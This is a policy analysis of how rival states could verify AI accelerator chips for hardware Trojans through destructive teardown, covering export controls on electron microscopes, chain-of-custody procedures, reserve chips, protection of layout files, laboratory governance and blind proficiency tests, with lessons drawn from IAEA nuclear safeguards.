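American defence laboratories have the most direct interest in finding Trojans. The Joint Federated Assurance Center links Pentagon organisations that assess software and hardware. Its laboratories offer to find and analyse vulnerabilities (GOMACTech's *JFAC Workshop*), and by law the centre must also develop assurance methods and threat models for microelectronics (PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4129*). The National Security Agency's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* describes three levels of hardware assurance for custom chips. The agency released a catalogue of threats and the best practices for the first level on 25 August 2026, according to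 the chip company Rambus.

The Pentagon also runs the Defense Microelectronics Activity in California, which can make replacement chips for older military equipment. Outside government, Battelle has a microelectronics assurance laboratory with SEMs, ion-beam imaging, a probe station and equipment for opening chip packages. These organisations may have examined leading-edge chips in secret, but a foreign government could not rely on their results unless it could check them.

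胜科纳米, a company in Suzhou, mainly sells failure, materials and reliability analysis of chips, according to the notes to its accounts (*财务报表附注*, 2026). This suggests that a Chinese verifier could find trained staff in China. Taiwan has similar independent companies, such as MA-tek and iST, as well as TSMC's own laboratories. Singapore has chip factories with their own analysts, and researchers at Nanyang Technological University have published methods for reading chip images.

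Germany's specialists include Hepp and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and the Fraunhofer institute AISEC. Switzerland, Germany and the United States also have synchrotrons, but researchers in many other fields compete for their beam time.

### Export controls on the instruments

In September 2024 the United States began to require a licence for exporting certain scanning electron microscopes (SEMs) to any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) explains that a specialised SEM can be used to reverse engineer chips and recover their designs. A verification laboratory does similar work. Officials presume approval for one group of allied countries and denial for two groups that include China. They judge other applications case by case. An exception allows exports without individual licences to countries that have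 adopted equivalent controls.

The control covers only SEMs with all six features listed in *Classification Details*, a summary of the entry. These include a stage accurate to within 30 nanometres, images of more than 200 million pixels and an overlap of less than 5% between neighbouring images. Other export rules may still apply to an SEM that lacks any of the six.

A laboratory in China could therefore try using ordinary SEMs. Overlapping the images by 10% instead of 5% would add about 11% to the number of tiles. Less accurate positioning would cause more stitching errors, but a verifier with the layout file could correct many of them. The American rule also added an entry for software that extracts layouts from SEM images, so the laboratory might have to write its own.

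Chinese institutions already own some of the other instruments, such as the transmission electron microscope in Guangzhou, which comes from the American company Thermo Fisher. The controls would probably slow a new laboratory in China and make the best equipment harder to obtain, without preventing teardown.

The European Union has similar restrictions. Its 2025 list of controlled goods added SEM equipment, according to Akin Gump's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, and exporters always need a licence to send listed goods out of the EU. A further update took effect on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* mentions new entries for chip-making equipment such as deposition and wafer-cleaning machines.

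These rules favour building a shared laboratory in a country that can import the instruments easily, such as Japan or an EU member state. China might regard such a site as too close to the United States. Singapore could be more acceptable to both countries, but its licence applications carry no presumption of approval or denial, so they would depend on case-by-case review or on Singapore adopting equivalent controls. The parties would need to settle this before ordering equipment, because a refused licence for one microscope could delay the whole laboratory.

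## Procedures between parties that distrust each other

Either party to an inspection can cheat. The inspected party may replace an altered chip with a genuine one before delivery to the laboratory. The verifier may falsely report an alteration or use the inspection to steal the chip's design. Good instruments don't prevent this, so the parties need a procedure whose results both they and other countries have reason to believe.

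### From selection to report

| Step | What the parties do | Cheating by the inspected party that this prevents | Cheating by the verifier that this prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Both contribute to a random draw from a fixed inventory | Steering the draw away from altered chips | Choosing a chip that its agents have already altered |
| Recording and sealing | Both photograph the board, note its serial numbers and attach their own seals | Swapping the chip after the draw | Claiming later that a different chip came from the data centre |
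| Transport | Staff from both sides travel with the locked container | Replacing the chip on the way | Altering the chip on the way |
| Confirming identity | Both check the seals and compare the chip with the photographs | Denying that the chip is theirs | Substituting a doctored chip |
| Splitting the work | A second random draw decides which laboratory gets which chip | Sending altered chips to a friendly laboratory | Sending every chip to a laboratory it controls |
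| Recording images | Both sides sign a hash of each image as the microscope records it | Having an alteration edited out | Having an alteration edited in |
| Reporting | The laboratory states its finding in an agreed form and keeps the evidence | Dismissing the finding as unsupported | Presenting an ambiguous difference as proof |

Before the random draw of chips for teardown, the inspected party submits a complete, numbered inventory. Each side's computer then generates a secret number of, say, 2,000 random digits and sends the other side a hash of it, which commits the sender to the number without revealing it. Once both sides have the hashes, they disclose their numbers and add them. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, the last five digits of the sum identify the first chip, the five digits before those identify the second, and so on. If at least one side chose its digits at random, neither can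 control the result. A party that sees the other's number first might dislike the outcome and refuse to disclose its own, so the agreement should treat a refusal as a failed inspection.

Inspectors should already be at the site during the draw. Countries with the IAEA's basic safeguards agreement get 24 hours' notice of an inspection, and those that have accepted its Additional Protocol get two hours or less, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Two hours would be long enough to swap several boards. The operator might also claim that the chosen chips had just left for another site. The same paper suggests requiring facilities to keep chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them, as the IAEA does with nuclear material. Operators should also keep failed boards, so that they can't withhold an altered chip by claiming it broke the week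 before.

Before unplugging a chip, the inspectors can have it sign a new random number. A valid signature matches the board to a key in the inventory, unless somebody has copied the key. The inspectors then photograph the package closely enough to record its scratches and surface texture, and each side attaches a seal that the other can't reproduce.

Nuclear inspectors face the risk that someone will alter a sample before it is analysed. *Maintaining continuity of knowledge on safeguards samples*, by Franssen, Islam and colleagues, describes a test in October 1990 at the IAEA's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria. The test identified several ways to change the contents of a sample vial before it reached the laboratory, during a period that could last from a few days to months. In response, the IAEA and an American support programme worked on secure containers for the vials. Part of the risk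 came from treating samples in the operator's own laboratory before shipping them. Chips can skip that step and go straight from the server into a secure container.

Laboratory staff who compare images don't need to know which site a chip came from. The IAEA removes the country and place of collection from its sample labels, according to its *Swipe Check* (2017). Coded labels would make it harder for an analyst to favour or frame a particular owner, although the chip's layout would still reveal who designed it.

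### When the examination destroys the evidence

*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on the forum of the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, discusses how anyone could check a laboratory's conclusion, such as a report of an altered gate, after the examination has destroyed the chip. The participants wanted many separate users to be able to trust a chip that one operator runs. They saw that a buyer could not settle the matter by testing spare chips privately, because the manufacturer and operator might collude and the operator also had to convince other people. They also asked whether the laboratory could stop the examination halfway and use the remains as evidence.

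They sketched the start of a protocol but did not complete it. The manufacturer registers every chip in a batch, and unpredictable random numbers from a public source determine which ones the laboratory analyzes. Whistleblowers can nominate others if they put down a deposit. The laboratory publishes its results. Another random draw assigns the remaining chips to buyers, which would make it hard for a manufacturer to direct altered chips to a particular customer.

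If a verifier falsely reports a change in every chip made from a mask set, the claim would soon fail, because anyone with another of those chips can examine the same spot. But examining other chips can't confirm or refute a report that a single chip was changed.

Reserve chips are the best protection for claims about alterations shared by all chips from a mask set. In nuclear inspections, the IAEA's model safeguards agreement similarly allows inspectors to watch an operator take and analyse samples, and to obtain duplicates. For chips, the parties could draw six from each mask set, examine three and lock away the other three under both sides' seals, which would cost about $206,000 in additional accelerators. The reserves should come from the same production lot as the examined chips, and preferably the same wafer, in case the foundry used a second set of masks. If the inspected party disputes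 a finding, a laboratory of its choice can open a reserve chip while the verifier watches.

Each side can nominate a laboratory, and the two can work in parallel, each stripping a chip made from the same masks. A change that both laboratories find is very hard to dismiss, but a disagreement may have an innocent cause. In a nuclear comparison reported in Nuclear Engineering International's *Inspection innovation*, the organisers randomly assigned samples to laboratories. Results from the IAEA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre agreed well, but one preparation method gave slightly different uranium ratios. Chip laboratories should therefore agree on how to strip a die before they compare results.

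Because a die can be stripped only once, two laboratories that want to examine the same one can take turns photographing each layer before anyone removes it. A second set of images of a security block's 15 wiring layers would add about 17 hours at the scanning speed assumed earlier, or 47 days at the speed of the 2023 blind test.

In joint witnessing, staff from both sides watch the work, which makes it difficult to substitute a chip or skip a step. However, a witness looking at a screen can't tell whether the microscope's software has altered the picture. Each side should therefore bring small test specimens whose structure only it knows, and be able to request, without warning, a second scan of any spot.

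The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits the explosive force of nuclear tests. Before ratifying it, they held the Joint Verification Experiments, in which each side's experts assessed the other's methods of measuring an explosion. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the experiments' success with leading to ratification in December 1990. The treaty's rules then allowed each side to operate its own instruments at the other's test site while the host's staff watched.

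Parties to an AI agreement could hold a similar trial, in which both laboratories strip the same type of chip and compare their results before either side depends on them. To authenticate the equipment, the verifier could supply two identical control computers for the microscope. The inspected party would pick one for use and take the other apart to look for hidden functions. Doing this with whole microscopes would be expensive, at about $3 million each.

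The microscope's computer calculates a hash of each raw image, and both sides sign the hash and keep a copy so that they can detect any later change to the image. The images can stay encrypted until a dispute, with each side holding half of the key. The signatures don't show that an image was genuine when the microscope recorded it, so the parties still need witnesses and test specimens.

If a change was made to only one chip, that chip is the most convincing evidence of it. When an analyst finds something unexplained, the laboratory should stop removing material, notify both sides and let each photograph the spot with its own microscope. Analysts therefore need to review each layer before the laboratory removes the next. One analyst would need about 24 hours to clear the expected false flags in a security block on the layer with the standard cells. The laboratory should also store the die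 in dry nitrogen, because exposed copper corrodes in air.

The Flashbots participants saw a problem with stopping part-way, because a chip normally proves its identity with secrets that it can no longer use once it stops working. They suggested hardware watermarks as one possible solution. The laboratory may also be able to read the serial number from the chip's fuses under a microscope, if it has kept that area intact. Somebody could program the same number into a substitute chip, so the analysts should also match accidental details, such as slightly misshapen wires, from one image to the next.

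| Safeguard | Value for an alteration shared by a mask set | Value for an alteration to one chip | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve chips | High | None | Depends on knowing which chips share masks |
| Two laboratories in parallel | High | Moderate, if both photograph the same layers | Different methods can give different results |
| Joint witnessing | Moderate | Moderate | Witnesses can't see what the software does |
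| Signed raw data | Moderate | Moderate | A false image can have a valid signature |
| Stopping part-way | Moderate, since other chips exist | High | Layers already removed survive only as images |

A verifier that wants to be believed should not accuse anyone based on a single chip unless the altered spot still exists and the accused party has had a chance to examine it.

### Contesting a finding

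An inspected party needs time to respond before the verifier makes an accusation public. It should be able to see the images of the disputed area, have a reserve chip or the half-stripped die examined, and offer an innocent explanation. Even a false explanation is useful, because the verifier can check it against records. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes how Syria told the IAEA that some material was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents indicated that it was for filtering acid. Similarly, the verifier can check a claimed mask revision against the revised layout file and other chips from the same period.

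The laboratory should report what it found, such as an extra connection at a certain position, and let others decide whether there was a violation. The IAEA separates these tasks. Wagman explains in *Life cycle of a sample* that the agency's analysts write evaluation reports, which groups of inspectors and other experts then consider together with everything else the agency knows about the country. An expert group for AI chips could likewise weigh teardown findings together with repair records, intelligence and field check results.

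An inspected party might block an examination rather than contest its result. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could presume a violation when one of them refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The agreement has to define refusal carefully, or a verifier could make unreasonable demands and treat every objection as evidence of guilt. The IAEA's model agreement has a procedure for disputes between a state and the agency over additional access. It also requires states to keep their records for at least five years, which would be a sensible minimum for chip images and custody logs.

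### Protecting the chip's design

The laboratory needs the chip's layout file, which is one of the designer's most valuable secrets. This is an obstacle for a Chinese verifier checking Nvidia's H20s. It also matters when an American verifier inspects chips in China, because the inspected party will want to see the evidence against it, which includes part of the layout.

Withholding the file gives only limited protection, because anyone with a chip and a good laboratory can photograph the circuits. But the file would save a competitor a great deal of work, and it has none of the errors that come from reading circuits off photographs. Baker and colleagues note that much of the intellectual property in leading AI chips has reportedly already been stolen, so deliberately disclosing the file may do less harm.

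The designer could disclose only the layout of the security block and of the wires that connect it to the rest of the processor. This would keep most of the design secret, but it would also hide any alteration outside the disclosed parts.

An open design for the block, as Shavit recommended for roots of trust, would remove much of the conflict. Baker and colleagues warn that publishing the details of a verification system can also help a cheater get around it, and suggest publishing only some of them. Publishing the design code isn't enough for a teardown, because the code doesn't contain the shapes on the chip. Those come partly from the foundry's library of standard cells, which is usually confidential, so the foundry would also have to release the drawings of the cells in the block.

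The laboratory can compare a chip with the designer's layout file without anyone there seeing the whole file. The designer loads the file into an isolated computer, the laboratory loads its images of the chip, and software outputs only a list of positions where the two differ. Identifying one cell among 20 million takes 25 bits, so a list of 1,440 flagged cells would be about 4.5 kilobytes. Analysts would also need to see the layout around each flagged cell to judge the mismatch, which would reveal more of the design.

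A dishonest verifier could load blank or doctored images, so that every cell counted as a mismatch and the computer revealed the layout piece by piece. The software should therefore accept only images that both sides have signed, and stop if there are too many mismatches. A dishonest designer could supply software that ignores certain changes, so the verifier should test it with changes of its own. Baker and colleagues point out that confidentiality technology is secure only on equipment that the verifier already has other reasons to trust. Running the comparison on the type of chip under suspicion would be circular. The parties could instead buy ordinary computers together and choose one at random.

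The software could return even less information, such as a single yes or no, but a "no" alone would give the inspected party nothing to contest. Baker and colleagues describe intermediate arrangements for technical checks in general, such as a fixed allowance of additional information or human auditors who volunteer to work in physical isolation. They also consider AI auditors, whose memory the parties could erase afterwards, but are unsure when these would be reliable enough.

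A neutral laboratory could hold the complete file and report to both sides. This would make it an attractive target for spies, particularly if it held files from several competing designers, so it should keep the files offline and delete them once the period for disputes has ended. For existing chips, the most workable arrangement is probably for a neutral laboratory to run the comparison on an isolated computer and release only the disputed areas. In future designs, an open security block would leave less to protect.

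### Who should run the laboratory

Baker and colleagues expect an inspected party to trust a third-party verifier more readily than a rival state, because a third party has less reason to steal information or sabotage equipment. However, a third party may take longer to set up and lacks the intelligence services of a major power. They suggest compromises, such as a national verification office that employs citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. A teardown laboratory could hire its microscope operators in the same way.

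*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft agreement between the United States and China. Under it, a joint technical body would coordinate verification, and the agreement would also support each country's own efforts to check compliance. For chip teardown, a shared laboratory could issue the official findings while national laboratories examine duplicate samples.

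The IAEA already works roughly this way. It has two laboratories at Seibersdorf and a joint one at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, according to an IAEA (2012) fact sheet. Other laboratories belong to member states. *Swipe Check* counted 18 accredited ones in 2017, including some in Russia and the United States. These outside laboratories also check duplicate samples, according to *The Fiji Times*.

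*Safeguards analytical services* (Deron and Wenzel, 1986) describes how the IAEA checked samples of nuclear material. While an IAEA inspector watched, the facility's own staff took the samples using a procedure agreed with the operator and the state. The IAEA compared the laboratories' results with the operator's and returned the leftover material to its country of origin. In a 1985 exercise at a reprocessing plant, the IAEA could report results within 30 days of sampling when everyone followed its model transfer procedure.

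Several features of nuclear sampling don't apply to chips. A processor can't be divided into nearly identical portions the way a well-mixed plutonium solution can. Two chips from the same mask set are interchangeable only when checking for changes made in the masks. Nuclear analysts also know which quantity to measure, such as the proportion of uranium-235, whereas a chip laboratory is searching for a change it can't specify in advance. Imaging a whole die would take many months, and a dispute could worsen in that time.

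Trade secrets are also harder to protect in chip inspections than in nuclear ones. The IAEA's model agreement allows a state to request a special accounting area around a commercially sensitive process. Inspectors can then measure the uranium that goes in and check that the same amount is accounted for when it comes out. A similar check doesn't work for a closed-off circuit block, because a block with a hidden trigger may produce normal outputs during every test. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that nuclear inspectors have managed without seeing much of the valuable research behind centrifuges and missiles, and that it is unclear whether AI inspectors could do the same.

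### Accreditation and blind tests

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. To accredit a laboratory under it, an outside body checks that the staff are competent and impartial, the methods are validated, the instruments are calibrated and the records allow others to trace each result. Accreditation would give both parties a common minimum standard for the laboratory's work. But it applies only to particular methods. A certificate for X-raying solder joints is no evidence that a laboratory can find an altered cell, and even a well-run laboratory may miss many alterations.

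To measure how well the laboratory detects alterations, the parties have to send it secretly altered chips. The IAEA similarly mixes blind quality-control samples with the real ones it sends to its network of laboratories. It also runs open proficiency tests. For a 2009 test that used moss-soil and water with added radioactive substances, it chose the concentrations and interfering materials to expose particular analytical problems. Organisers of a chip test should likewise include both easy and difficult alterations and report the results for each separately.

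The number of test chips limits what the parties can conclude. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 90%, the laboratory would have to detect every one of 29 altered chips. This test would cost about $2 million, not counting the cost of altering the chips. If the laboratory detected 18 out of 20, the parties could be confident only that sensitivity was above about 72%. At that sensitivity, the random sample needed to find an altered chip in a fleet where 1% are altered would grow from 230 to about 320. The test should also include unaltered chips to measure false alarms.

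Organisers can imitate changes to the masks more cheaply by editing the layout file, as the researchers did in the 2023 blind test. The laboratory receives a genuine chip and a file with many secret edits, so one chip provides many tests. The organisers should spread the edits over several chips, since one badly polished die could otherwise spoil every test. To test detection of tampering after sale, somebody has to alter real chips with an ion beam. These chips should arrive with ordinary seals and paperwork so that the laboratory can't recognise them.

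The Flashbots participants also proposed planting altered chips to catch laboratories that skip the analysis. The manufacturer would commit to a secret list of these chips in advance and reveal it after the analysis. The participants did not resolve what should happen if a laboratory passes a chip that is on the list or flags one that isn't.

If the laboratory passes a listed chip, either it missed the alteration or the manufacturer lied about making one. Both parties can settle this by having staff who have no contact with the laboratory witness and photograph the alteration as it is made. If the laboratory flags an unlisted chip, it should follow the normal procedure for a suspected alteration, which begins with stopping work on the die.

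A manufacturer could also use the list to cheat, by putting its real Trojans on it and explaining any discovery as a planned test. The parties should therefore fix the number of test chips in advance, prepare them together and account for every one afterwards, so that none ends up in a data centre.
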